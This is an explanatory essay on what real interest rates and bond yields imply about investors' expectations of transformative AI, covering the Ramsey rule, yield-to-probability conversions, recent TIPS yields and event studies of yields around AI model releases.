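Prices can reflect an answer quickly when it already exists and somebody knows it or can work it out. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, fell by about 12% that day, far more than those of the other main contractors. A presidential commission took until June to confirm that a booster had failed. Chow and colleagues also cite the economist Armen Alchian, who found that lithium producers' shares had risen by 461% after the United States announced its hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, while producers of other candidate metals saw no such rise. Alchian concluded that the bomb contained lithium, which was a secret at the time, and his employer, the RAND Corporation, suppressed the paper.

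Nobody knows yet when transformative AI will arrive, so asset prices cannot reflect inside knowledge of the date. As it gets close, staff at an AI company, its suppliers and its customers might see the signs months before the public does, and their trades could move prices quickly, as trades in Vienna and Berlin did in July 1914. Asset prices should therefore be more informative about AI in the next year or two than about AI in the 2040s.

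The other argument for trusting markets is that traders could earn a lot by correcting them. Chow and colleagues estimated how much they could earn if long-term rates were three percentage points too low. Privately held Treasuries had an average duration of about four years, so a three-point rise would cut their value by roughly 12%, or $2 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to run accounted for slightly more than half of that sensitivity, or about $1 trillion. Professional investors seem unlikely to ignore a sum like that, but they would earn it only when yields rose. A fund that bet on a rise some time in the next thirty years would have to keep its clients until then.

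## What real interest rates should do if transformative AI is expected

Chow and colleagues argue from standard economics that real interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI. People have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer in a few years, or if they expect to be dead. If enough investors came to hold either belief, there would be fewer lenders and more borrowers, and real interest rates would rise until lending became attractive again.

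### The Ramsey rule

A dollar next year is worth less to a saver than a dollar now for two reasons. The first is impatience, which economists write as ρ. If ρ is 1%, impatience alone makes a dollar next year worth about 99 cents today. The second is growth: people meet their most pressing needs first, so someone who consumes more next year will gain less from each extra dollar then.

How much less depends on σ, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift consumption over time when interest rates change. If σ is 1, each 1% rise in consumption makes an extra dollar worth about 1% less. If σ is 0.5, it makes the dollar worth 2% less. With consumption growing at a rate g, the value of an extra dollar falls by g/σ a year. The saver breaks even when the real interest rate, r, makes up for both losses:

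r = ρ + g/σ.

If the real interest rate were lower than the Ramsey rule implies, people would save less and borrow more until it rose.

Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real rate of 2%, close to the rate in rich countries when they wrote the paper. Growth of 30%, their threshold for transformative AI, gives 31%. That figure depends heavily on σ, which economists usually put between 0.2 and 2. The real rate would be 16% with σ at 2 and 151% with σ at 0.2. All three rates are far above the real rates in their data, which never exceeded 5%.

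The rule applies only to long horizons. When a central bank raises interest rates to fight inflation, growth slows, so high real rates coincide with low growth over a year or two. Chow and colleagues therefore look at yields on bonds with maturities of ten years or more. They also find that the slope of the rule, 1/σ, stays the same in simple models where people can't borrow freely or where generations overlap, although the level of the interest rate changes.

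### Adding extinction and uncertainty

Nobody knows next year's growth rate, so the saver has to average over the possibilities. The general condition is the Euler equation:

1 = (1 + r) × e^(−ρ) × s × E[value of a dollar next year / value of a dollar now].

Here s is the probability that humanity survives the year, and E is the average over all the ways the year could go. If growth varies around its average in a bell curve, the equation simplifies to

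r = ρ + δ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²),

where δ is the yearly rate of extinction and Var is the variance of growth. Without uncertainty or extinction, this is the Ramsey rule again.

Extinction risk raises real interest rates in the same way as impatience, because lenders want more interest when humanity might not survive to spend the repayment. A 25% chance of extinction each year would raise the real rate by 29 points, as much as a jump in growth from 1% to 30%. An analyst who saw a 31% rate could not tell whether investors feared extinction or expected rapid growth. Bonds are therefore a good gauge of how soon investors expect transformative AI, but a poor gauge of whether they expect it to go well.

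The variance term has a minus sign because uncertainty lowers interest rates. An extra dollar is worth most in bad years, so people save more when the future is uncertain.

### From a probability to a yield

Investors are unlikely to be certain about AI, so we need to ask how much a given probability of transformative AI would move a bond's yield. Take an inflation-protected bond that makes a single payment of $1 in 30 years. Growth is normally 1%, so the bond yields 2%. Suppose growth has a probability p of jumping to 30% from year 10 and staying there.

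If the jump never comes, the bond is worth 54.9 cents today. If it does come, the bond earns 2% for ten years and must earn 31% for the next twenty, so it is worth only 0.17 cents. The market price is the average of the two, weighted by probability. With p at 20%,

price = 0.8 × 54.9 + 0.2 × 0.17 = 43.9 cents,

which is a yield of 2.7%.

| Chance of AI from year 10 | Yield if AI brings 30% growth | Yield if AI brings extinction | Simple average of the yields with and without fast growth |
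|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.35% | 2.35% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 2.74% | 2.74% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 4.30% | 4.31% | 11.7% |
| 80% | 7.32% | 7.36% | 17.5% |

Investors average prices across possible futures, and nearly all of the bond's price comes from the futures in which AI does not transform the economy. At p = 20%, the futures with rapid growth contribute only 0.03 cents out of 43.9. A 20% chance of the jump therefore lowers the bond's price by about a fifth, which, spread over 30 years, adds only 0.74 points a year to the yield. The last column mistakenly averages yields instead, so at p = 20% it adds a fifth of the difference between the yield with no jump and the 21.3% the bond would yield if investors were sure of the jump. Extinction gives almost exactly the same yields as rapid growth because it replaces a payoff worth 0.17 cents with one worth nothing.

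This gives a simple way to go from a yield back to a probability:

p ≈ 1 − e^(−30 × extra yield).

One extra percentage point on a 30-year bond corresponds to a chance of about 26% that growth rises to 30% a year. Changing σ hardly affects this result, since a dollar is worth almost nothing after two decades of 30% growth at any plausible σ. The choice of σ matters much more if growth accelerates only modestly. A 20% chance of growth rising to 5% would add only 0.4 points to the yield. Halperin likewise said in a podcast interview, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), that growth of 5% would be hard to read out of interest rates.

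A 30-year yield is also a poor guide to the date of the jump. Moving the jump from year 10 to year 5 would leave the 30-year yield at 2.74% but raise the ten-year yield from 2% to 3.7%. If investors saw a 20% chance of a jump in year 10, the 20-year yield would be 3.05%, higher than the 30-year yield, because the same loss would be spread over fewer years. A hump in the yield curve would therefore be a better clue to an AI timeline than a high yield at any single maturity.

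In their original post, Chow and colleagues ran a fuller version of this calculation using Cotra's 2022 forecast. That forecast gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, rising to 4% by the late 2030s, for a total of about 63% over 30 years. They assumed the AI would have a 15% chance of causing extinction and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30%. In their model, the 30-year real rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI was impossible. Varying the chance of extinction between zero and 100% moved the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

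The timeline mattered far more. A 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 added 0.5 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and a 20% chance added 1.1 points. A 50% chance by 2032 added 6.5 points, and a 50% chance by 2027 added 13 points. As a rule of thumb, a constant yearly chance of 1% adds about one point to the yield.

The 30-year real yield at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. The model's no-AI rate was already more than a percentage point too high, so Chow and colleagues relied on the three-percentage-point difference between its two rates. They concluded that investors were putting very little weight on transformative AI within ten years.

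### Whether growth moves real rates in practice

To test whether the Ramsey rule, a theoretical result, holds in practice, Chow and colleagues compared ten-year real rates with the growth that professional forecasters expected over the next ten years. They measured real rates using inflation-linked bonds from the countries that sell them. They also subtracted Consensus Economics inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields, which gave them data for many more countries. They adjusted both measures for the risk of government default.

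The table shows how many points the real rate rose for each extra point of expected growth. The first number in each cell is for consumption growth and the second is for GDP growth.

| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Level of rates and growth | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.19 / 0.19 |
| Change from one survey to the next | 0.50 / 0.99 | 0.23 / 0.42 |
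| Change over two years | 0.44 / 0.41 | 0.28 / 0.33 |
| Change over five years | 0.63 / 0.40 | 0.82 / 0.89 |

Every estimate is positive, and nearly all are statistically significant at the 5% level. If the theory holds, each one is an estimate of 1/σ. The twelve estimates based on changes, which Chow and colleagues trust more than those based on levels, average 0.53, about half the value they assumed to get 31%. At 0.53, a jump in growth from 1% to 30% would raise real rates by about 15 percentage points.

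But in the regressions on changes, expected growth explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in real rates. Chow and colleagues also removed cases in which expected GDP growth moved by more than half a point between surveys, because they thought these were mostly noise. Their estimates therefore describe small revisions, such as from 2% to 2.3%. Applying them to a revision from 2% to 30% means extrapolating to a change nearly a hundred times larger.

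A comparison of real yields with later growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada found that higher yields preceded faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. Each extra percentage point of yield went with roughly one extra point of growth. By that relationship, yields at the end of 2022 pointed to average growth over the following decade of 2.6% a year in the United States and 0.7% in Britain. Nobody can check those forecasts until the end of 2032. The evidence behind them is thin, because American data start in 1999 and so cover little more than two separate ten-year periods. Growth and real yields also both drifted down over those years in all four countries, which would make them look related even if yields did not predict growth.

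Longer records show a much weaker link between growth and real rates. Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West compared safe real rates in the United States with more than 20 possible causes, mostly over 1890 to 2016. Measures of the population's age had the expected correlations with real rates, but productivity growth did not. Using data from many countries going back to the nineteenth century, James Hamilton and colleagues concluded that the link between growth and the natural rate was far looser than economists generally believed. Claudio Borio and colleagues studied 19 countries since 1870 and found the expected relationships in some periods, especially the last 30 years, but not over the whole sample. Real rates shifted more reliably when countries changed how they ran monetary policy.

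Kenneth Rogoff, Barbara Rossi and Paul Schmelzing, whose data go back the furthest, found that long-term real rates drifted down for centuries and that neither population nor productivity convincingly explained the path. If growth drove real rates, the industrial revolution should have pushed them up.

Chow and colleagues reply that these studies measure real rates badly. Inflation-linked bonds did not exist for most of the period, so researchers have to estimate what inflation people expected, usually from past inflation. In September 2023, US prices had risen by 3.7% over the past year, and a simple model based on past inflation would have forecast about the same for the next year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. An error of one percentage point is as large as most of the effects researchers are looking for. Old government bonds also carried a serious risk of default. Schmelzing's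 estimates of real rates rise sharply during the Napoleonic wars, probably because lenders feared default. The long decline since then may partly reflect governments becoming safer borrowers.

The reply is fair on default but weaker on inflation, because the long-run studies look at decades, over which errors in yearly forecasts should largely cancel out. Inflation-linked yields also go back only to 1985. Nearly all of that record falls in the period when Borio and colleagues found the link too, so there is no way to tell whether Chow and colleagues' positive result comes from better data or a favourable period.

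The industrial revolution is weaker evidence against the Ramsey rule than it looks. It raised growth in income per person by perhaps one or two percentage points, over several generations. At σ = 1, the rule would predict a rise in real rates of the same size, which a gradual fall in default risk could easily hide. A jump to 30% growth would be far harder to hide. Chow and colleagues make the same argument about ageing populations and other influences on real rates. This argument is the best reason to apply the rule to transformative AI even though the rule works poorly in ordinary times.

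The extinction half of the theory has only indirect support. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there who could expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. In an experiment, also in Malawi, people invested more in crops and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about life expectancy. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results fit the idea that people who expect to die sooner invest less. But no individual's savings can move a national interest rate, and we have no record of real rates during a period when many investors feared extinction.

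### Cases where growth would not raise rates

The Ramsey rule depends on money becoming less valuable as people get richer, and there are three ways that might fail to happen.

An expected AI boom can still affect interest rates when people care about how much they consume compared with others. Suppose people value the gap between their own consumption and some fraction of the average. As long as the fraction is below 100%, the gap grows as fast as consumption does, and the effect on interest rates is as large as in the simple rule. Rates would not move if people cared only about relative consumption, because a boom that made everyone ten times richer would leave each person feeling no better off, and an extra dollar would be worth as much as before.

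A more serious objection to expecting higher rates is that AI may create new goods. The economist Philip Trammell has shown that if new products keep appearing, an extra dollar can stay valuable however rich people become. A millionaire in 1900 could not buy antibiotics. Someone who expects AI to produce a treatment for ageing in 2045 has a strong reason to save for it now. In Trammell's model, the prospect of rapid growth would leave real rates unchanged. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), argues that if a dollar buys much better goods in the future, people will want to save more and rates should fall.

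Whether this exception holds depends on how quickly valuable new goods would arrive compared with growth in the things people already buy. No one has good evidence on this, since even economists who study past inventions disagree about how much those inventions were worth. The exception applies only to AI that makes people better off, so extinction risk would still raise interest rates.

Uncertainty can also reverse the effect. Suppose that with σ = 1 there is a 90% chance that a saver's consumption will rise by 10% next year and a 10% chance that it will fall by half. Its average growth is 4%, and if that growth were certain, the real rate would be about 5%. But an extra dollar in the bad case would be worth twice as much to the saver as it is today, and the Euler equation gives a real rate of −0.8%. People who might lose their jobs to AI could face this kind of risk.

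If AI made growth faster and more variable for everyone, uncertainty would cancel the rise in real interest rates only if it were enormous, with a standard deviation of about 76 percentage points a year at 30% growth. The prediction of higher rates is more vulnerable to an uneven outcome, in which bondholders expect to be among the losers. In the original post, Chow and colleagues argued that this matters less than it seems, because wealthy investors have the most influence on asset prices and 30% growth could hardly happen without benefiting most of the economy. Others have built the unevenness into full models. In one, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), interest rates fall to near zero as growth rises to 11%.

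### Competing for a share of AI

Unequal gains from AI can also push rates up. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that when AI takes over people's jobs, their wages will go to whoever controls the AI. In the model, each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth on the day transformative AI arrives, and a parameter λ sets how strongly. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share, and the model matches Chow and colleagues' without extinction. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour.

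Each household then has a second reason to build up wealth before the deadline. But because every household does the same, they all consume less and none gets ahead. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma.

The table shows the real interest rates in the first year, using two sets of AI timelines.

| | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
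|---|---|---|---|---|
| No competition (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| Shares proportional to wealth (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| Shares strongly favour the rich (λ = 4) | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

If this is right, expectations of AI would affect even one-year rates, and low rates would be stronger evidence against short timelines than Chow and colleagues thought.

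The result depends on an assumption about bonds. In Maresca's model, only productive capital, such as factories and machines, earns its owner a share of AI labour. Bonds earn no share, so they have to pay much more interest before anyone will hold them. If government bonds also earned a share, households would have the same extra reason to buy them, and the gap between the interest rate and the return on capital would disappear. The extra saving would then push interest rates down, as it does to the return on capital in the model. Either assumption could be right. Shares in an AI company might give their owner a claim on AI labour that a Treasury bond does not, but a bondholder could also sell the bond and buy shares the day before transformative AI arrives.

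Households in the model also save around 80% of output, which Maresca accepts is extreme. They all have the same wealth and the same beliefs about AI. In reality, only a few people would join the race, and they would have far less effect on interest rates.

### What else moves real rates

Real rates respond to anything that changes how much people want to save or borrow. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, models the main influences on the natural rate in rich countries and finds that together they have lowered it by about 5 percentage points since 1970. Growth slowed, populations grew more slowly, and people saved more for old age because they lived longer after retiring. Investors demanded a larger premium for holding risky assets and accepted lower returns on safe ones. Rising public debt pushed the rate up because governments had to attract more lenders. Rachel puts the natural rate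 in 2025 at about 0.6% without any new forces, with a plausible range of zero to 1.2%.

Rachel then asks what could push the natural rate up again. In one scenario, AI adds 0.75 percentage points to yearly productivity growth for a decade and 0.25 points after that, while also raising profits and reducing workers' share of income. The natural rate rises by about one point. A lasting fear of inflation, which would make government bonds seem less safe, also adds about one point, but much faster. Paying for pensions with borrowed money, which raises public debt to over 170% of GDP, also raises the rate noticeably.

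These scenarios make a high yield hard to interpret. In the worked example, an extra percentage point of yield on a 30-year bond implied a 26% chance of transformative AI. Rachel gets about the same increase from an AI boom that is large by historical standards but far from transformative, or from investors who worry about inflation and have never thought about AI.

### Real yields since January 2023

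Real yields have risen a long way since Chow and colleagues published their post. The table uses the latest figures available for each maturity.

| Date | 10-year | 20-year | 30-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 1.6% | about 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Start of 2026 | – | 2.39% | 2.63% |
| May 2026 | – | 2.48% | 2.73% |
| July 2026 | 2.50% | – | 3.05% |
| 20 August 2026 | – | – | 2.97% |
| Early December 2026 | 2.95% | – | – |

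The 20-year figure for 2022 is inferred from the yields on either side of it. The figures for early 2026 come from Convextrade's *20Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026) and *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*. The July figures come from Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields* (2026). Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports the August auction, which produced the highest yield on a new 30-year TIPS since 2001. The ten-year yield has climbed since the summer to 2.95%, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026). That probably puts the 20-year yield at around 3% and the 30-year yield somewhat above 3%.

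The bet on rising rates has therefore made money. A rise of 1.4 percentage points would cut the price of the long-term TIPS fund that Chow and colleagues suggested betting against by roughly a quarter. Holding the bet cost little, because short-term interest rates were high for much of the period. Yields can rise fast enough to produce most of a year's gain in a few months. The Treasury sold a 30-year TIPS in February 2026 at a real yield of 2.47%, and by the August auction its price, before adjusting for inflation, had dropped by about a tenth.

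But the rise is only about half of the three points that Cotra's timeline implied in 2023, and most of it seems to have had other causes. Tipswatch attributes the 2026 increase mainly to inflation from the war with Iran, along with heavy borrowing by governments and companies. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that real yields jumped after the war began, as they had after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025. When the 30-year nominal yield reached its highest level since 2004 in September, *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher* (Phillips, 2026) linked the move to fear of inflation and a strong report on the economy. But *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) points out that most of the increase in ten-year yields since February was in real yields, so investors were asking for more than compensation for higher prices.

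Halperin noted in March 2026 that technology companies were borrowing tens of billions of dollars to build AI data centres, and thought this was probably already raising interest rates. This borrowing increases the demand for money today, so it would push up rates even if no investor expected the economy to grow at 30%.

The shape of the yield curve gives no sign of a short timeline either. In May 2026 the 20-year real yield was a quarter of a point below the 30-year yield, whereas a 20% chance of transformative AI in year 10 would put it 0.3 points above. This evidence is limited, because an ordinary term premium raises yields on longer bonds and could hide a small AI-driven rise in the 20-year yield.

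Turning the current yield into a probability requires knowing what that yield would be without AI, and estimates differ widely. The table applies the conversion from the worked example to a 30-year real yield of 3%.

| Assumed yield without AI | Extra yield | Implied chance of transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8%, the no-AI rate in Chow and colleagues' model | 0.2 points | 6% |
| 1.6%, the yield at the end of 2022 | 1.4 points | 34% |
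| 0.6%, Rachel's natural rate for 2025 | 2.4 points | 51% |

The last row overstates the case because Rachel's figure leaves out the term premium that long bonds normally carry. Halperin's view is close to the first row. In March, when the 30-year real yield was 2.75%, he described it as the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms, and said that investors were not pricing in explosive growth. Early TIPS yields support him. The 30-year yield reached 4.40% between 1998 and 2001, when the market was new, the bonds were hard to trade, and investors were excited about the internet.

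## Why yields fell when new AI models were released

Real yields have risen since 2022, but inflation, government borrowing and many other factors affected them at the same time as AI. An event study of AI news partly avoids this problem. If investors saw each new model as a sign that transformative AI was closer, the Ramsey rule implies that real yields should have risen around the releases. They fell instead, and economists disagree about why.

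### Thirty releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied new flagship models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four companies that most consistently ranked near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of models. The 30 release dates run from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and 16 of them are in 2025. On average, Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

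The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks may explain some of this, since companies often give outsiders early access. The testing organisation METR, for example, had GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But yields would also fall early if companies happened to release models soon after other news that lowered yields.

The releases were so frequent that their effects are hard to separate. In 2025 almost every trading day lay within three weeks of a release. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, for example, three trading days before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that splits each day's change in yields among nearby releases, then added up the daily effects over a window around the release. This assumes that every release moves yields in the same pattern and that overlapping effects add together. They call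 the method imperfect but better than ignoring the overlap.

### Could it be a coincidence?

Yields move every day for many reasons, so 30 arbitrary dates could also show a fall. Andrews and Farboodi used two tests to see how often that would happen.

The permutation test used 5,000 sets of random dates, with as many in each calendar year as there were real releases, and counted how often the random dates produced changes in yields as extreme as the real ones. It assumes that release dates are as good as random within a year. The time-shift test kept the real dates and moved the history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for companies rushing out a model in response to a rival's, but it assumes that yields behave in much the same way throughout. The test also excludes every release after 7 July 2025, because it needs 199 trading days of later data.

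The table shows p-values, each the probability of a change at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields. Testing many bonds makes a chance result more likely, so Andrews and Farboodi corrected the p-values for the number of bonds. They also split the releases into good and bad news about AI progress, using a forecast described below.

| Releases | Trading days on each side | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
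|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news about AI progress | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 with good news about AI progress | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news about AI progress | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 with bad news about AI progress | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The evidence from all 30 releases together is moderate. Doubling the smaller p-value to account for testing both windows gives about 0.08 for the permutation test, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The evidence from the 17 good-news releases is stronger, with a p-value of about 0.014 after doubling.

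### Good news and bad news about progress

Andrews and Farboodi used a Metaculus question about the date of the first "general" AI to decide which releases were good news. For this question, a general AI is a single system that passes a demanding Turing test, has general robotic abilities and does well on tests of knowledge. They counted a release as good news about the rate of progress if the median forecast date moved earlier between 15 trading days before the release and 15 days after it, and as bad news if the date moved later.

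Yields fell mainly around good-news releases. Around bad-news releases, the changes were smaller and not statistically significant. Yields also tended to fall more when forecasters brought their date forward more. Andrews and Farboodi ranked the releases by the change in the forecast date and by the change in the ten-year TIPS yield, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 over a 15-day window. For ordinary ten-year Treasuries, the correlation was 0.50. Over a 30-day window, the two correlations fell to 0.22 and 0.15, and neither was significant.

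The good-news pattern held up in most robustness checks. Its direction stayed the same when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three dates, although dropping some sets of two or three made it statistically insignificant. It also remained when they controlled for surprises in economic data, expected stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news. The falls in long-term yields were still unusually large when they replaced the random dates in the permutation test with the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, big technology conferences, inflation and jobs reports, and Treasury auctions. The direction was also the same in each of 2022–23, 2024 and 2025, though these periods contained only five, three and nine good-news releases.

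OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The ten-year Treasury yield fell by about 0.2 percentage points between 10 and 15 March as investors worried about banks, and hardly any of that fall can have been due to AI. Yields still fell on average across the releases when this date is excluded, but it shows how much unrelated news can affect the change measured around a single release.

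### Open releases had the opposite effect

Customers can use a closed model only through the company's own service, while anyone can download an open-weight model and run or modify it. Nearly all the models in the four-company sample are closed. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) added open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, for a total of 47 releases, 24 closed and 23 open.

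Yields on long-term Treasuries fell by about 10 basis points around the typical release of a closed model and rose by about 10 around the typical release of an open one. The pooled effect was close to zero. Yields on corporate bonds and TIPS followed the same pattern, though the changes in TIPS yields were smaller. The rise around open releases was harder to distinguish from the general trend than the fall around closed ones. Björkegren also tested other possible explanations for the difference, but the model's quality, its distance from the best model available and whether an open model was Chinese made no meaningful difference.

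The direction of the Metaculus forecast made no meaningful difference either, which conflicts with the good-news result. The two studies use different releases and end at different times, and neither has enough events to show which result is right. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their list, yields still fell around good-news releases, but the result was less significant. Björkegren's estimates imply roughly this pattern. If closed releases lower yields by 10 basis points and open ones raise them by 10, the average change is a fall of about 3.6 basis points across 30 closed and 14 open releases, and close to zero across Björkegren's nearly even list.

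Whether "AI news" lowers yields therefore depends on which models an economist counts as news.

### The natural rate rose anyway

Christensen and Rudebusch asked whether AI could explain why the natural rate of interest, r*, has risen. Most estimates show a rise of about one percentage point since 2020. In the Blue Chip survey, forecasters' long-run projections of the real policy rate rose by one point between 2020 and 2025, after falling by more than two points before the pandemic. Fed officials' long-run projections also rose, as did estimates from all four bond-market models that Christensen and Rudebusch use, although the models' estimates differ by about a point on any given day.

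They used three-day windows instead of six- or twelve-week ones. They argue that investors with money at stake have a strong incentive to work out quickly what news means, and that long windows pick up too much unrelated news. They added up the changes in r* in the windows around 26 AI releases, 52 pieces of news about the federal budget and every scheduled meeting of the Federal Reserve's policy committee. The table shows the totals in basis points from each estimate's lowest point, in 2020 or 2021, to September 2025.

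| Model of r* | All days | Budget news | AI releases | Fed meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch | +96 | +17 | −27 | −31 |
| D'Amico, Kim and Wei | +147 | +34 | −35 | −39 |
| TIPS only | +123 | +18 | −26 | −16 |
| TIPS only, adjusted for liquidity | +100 | +21 | −23 | −6 |

AI releases lowered r* on every measure. Budget news accounted for about a fifth of the rise in r*, and most of the rise is unexplained. The rise came mainly between 2021 and 2023, so much of it predates ChatGPT. Christensen and Rudebusch suggest looking at global forces, such as the partial reversal of free trade and free movement of capital. Rachel estimates that this reversal could add about half a percentage point to r* if countries such as China invested less in Western assets.

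The ten-year TIPS yield fell by about 97 basis points over the AI windows, much more than r* did. Part of the gap arises because r* covers only years six to ten. TIPS-based forward rates for the same years fell by about 63 basis points. Less than half of that fall came from lower expected real short rates, and the rest came from lower premia. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from the investment firm PIMCO, finds a similar split. Using a Federal Reserve staff model, it attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to lower term premia. PIMCO manages bond funds, so it has an interest in the claim that AI is good for bonds, but its figures are consistent with those of the Fed and Brookings economists.

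The totals for Fed meetings show that patterns in sums like these may not last. The economist Sebastian Hillenbrand found that most of the fall in long-term US yields between 1989 and 2021 occurred in three-day windows around Fed meetings. Christensen and Rudebusch extended the data to September 2025 and found that this pattern, which had lasted three decades, had disappeared within a few years. Yields still slipped around the meetings but rose strongly overall. The AI pattern has existed for only three years, so it could prove temporary too.

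The average three-day fall in the ten-year Treasury yield was about 4 basis points per AI release, and most of the statistical tests in the three-day study are significant only at the 10% level. Together, the studies give good evidence that yields fell around releases of closed models, but no evidence that investors demanded higher real rates because of those releases.

### Slower growth or fewer extremes

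In the simplest model of bond prices, the falls could mean that investors expected slower consumption growth or saw a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited plenty. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, covered 15 releases in 2023 and 2024 and interpreted the falls this way. The July 2026 version doubles the sample and presents this interpretation as only one of several.

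Andrews and Farboodi looked at TIPS forward rates beyond ten years, assuming AI will take about that long to start affecting growth. These rates fell by 0.098 percentage points per release, compared with other dates. If the fall is entirely due to lower expected growth, multiplying it by the elasticity σ gives the change in expected growth. With σ at 0.5, investors cut their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points per release. If the fall is entirely due to extreme outcomes becoming less likely, the annual probability of such an outcome fell by 0.098 percentage points per release, because extinction risk moves the rate one for one.

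Each change is small, but 30 of them add up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected annual growth, or 2.93 points in the annual probability of an extreme outcome. Both totals are hard to believe. Forecasters usually expect long-run US growth of about 2% a year, so the first would leave only about 0.5%, during a period when AI capabilities improved quickly. The second would mean that investors in late 2022, before ChatGPT, put the chance of an extreme outcome at 2.93% a year or more, then became less worried with each new model. The real forward rate for years 11 to 20 was about 1.6% at the time, so without that risk it would have been about −1.3%.

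A lower perceived chance of extreme outcomes cannot be the only reason yields fell. Suppose the chance that money will be useless in 15 years falls from 20% to 19%. An ordinary Treasury and a TIPS that both mature in 15 years should each gain about 1.25%, because the chance that their payments will be worth something has risen from 80% to 81%. The ratio of their prices should stay the same. But around AI releases, ordinary Treasuries with maturities of nine years or more gained relative to TIPS, so investors must also have changed their minds about something else, perhaps long-run inflation.

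Slower growth passes that test and fits the fall in TIPS yields. But it would mean that investors expected less growth when forecasters brought forward the date of general AI. This is possible, since some economists think automation could hold back growth. Christensen and Rudebusch looked for evidence in saving rates and surveys of inflation expectations, but found none for this or any other explanation.

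### Fear and caution

Uncertainty also lowers real rates, and Andrews and Farboodi could test one version of this explanation. If AI news made investors less sure about long-run growth, that uncertainty would build up over time, and forward rates would fall more at longer horizons. But forward rates fell by about the same amount at every maturity beyond ten years, so uncertainty about economy-wide growth seems to have played little part.

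The test is less informative about people's fear of losing their own jobs, which need not grow with the horizon in the same way. PIMCO suggests that households at greater risk of being replaced by AI may save more and want safer assets, even if the economy as a whole does well.

In another version, investors fear a disaster that leaves them poor but alive. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper written mostly by AI agents, models a sudden surge in AI that displaces investors' consumption. In the model, investors buy AI shares as insurance, which raises the price of those shares. Andrews and Farboodi point out that the same fear could raise bond prices, because survivors could still spend what their bonds pay. This explanation fits the fall in TIPS yields and implies bigger falls on news of faster progress. It also implies that share prices should have risen, but neither the S&P 500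 nor Nvidia moved unusually around these releases.

### Gains that miss the bondholders

Real interest rates could be very low during an AI boom if the growth goes to shareholders and everyone else sets the price of government bonds. Suppose shareholders expect their consumption to grow by 10% a year because of AI, and everyone else expects theirs to fall by 1% a year because their work is worth less. With σ at 0.5 and impatience at 1%, the Ramsey rule implies a real interest rate of 21% for shareholders and −1% for everyone else. The low rate can last only if something stops shareholders from borrowing from everyone else until rates rise. They may be unable to borrow enough, or may find it too risky.

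Caleb Maresca built this into a full model in the 2026 paper that Marginal Revolution quotes. In it, the safe rate is near zero, and the extra return that investors demand on shares rises from 6% to more than 20% as growth climbs from 2% to 11%. Maresca (2025) had predicted much higher interest rates because households would race to build up wealth. Both models start from standard assumptions, and their opposite results show how much the direction of interest rates depends on who holds bonds and what else those people can own.

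This explanation fits the fall in TIPS yields and explains why the falls came with good news about AI progress. It may also be the best fit for Björkegren's result. Closed models leave the gains with a few companies and their shareholders, while open models let any firm use the technology, which could spread the gains more widely. The people who price bonds would then expect to be richer, and yields would rise. Björkegren raises this possibility but also considers another, that open models lead more firms to borrow and invest.

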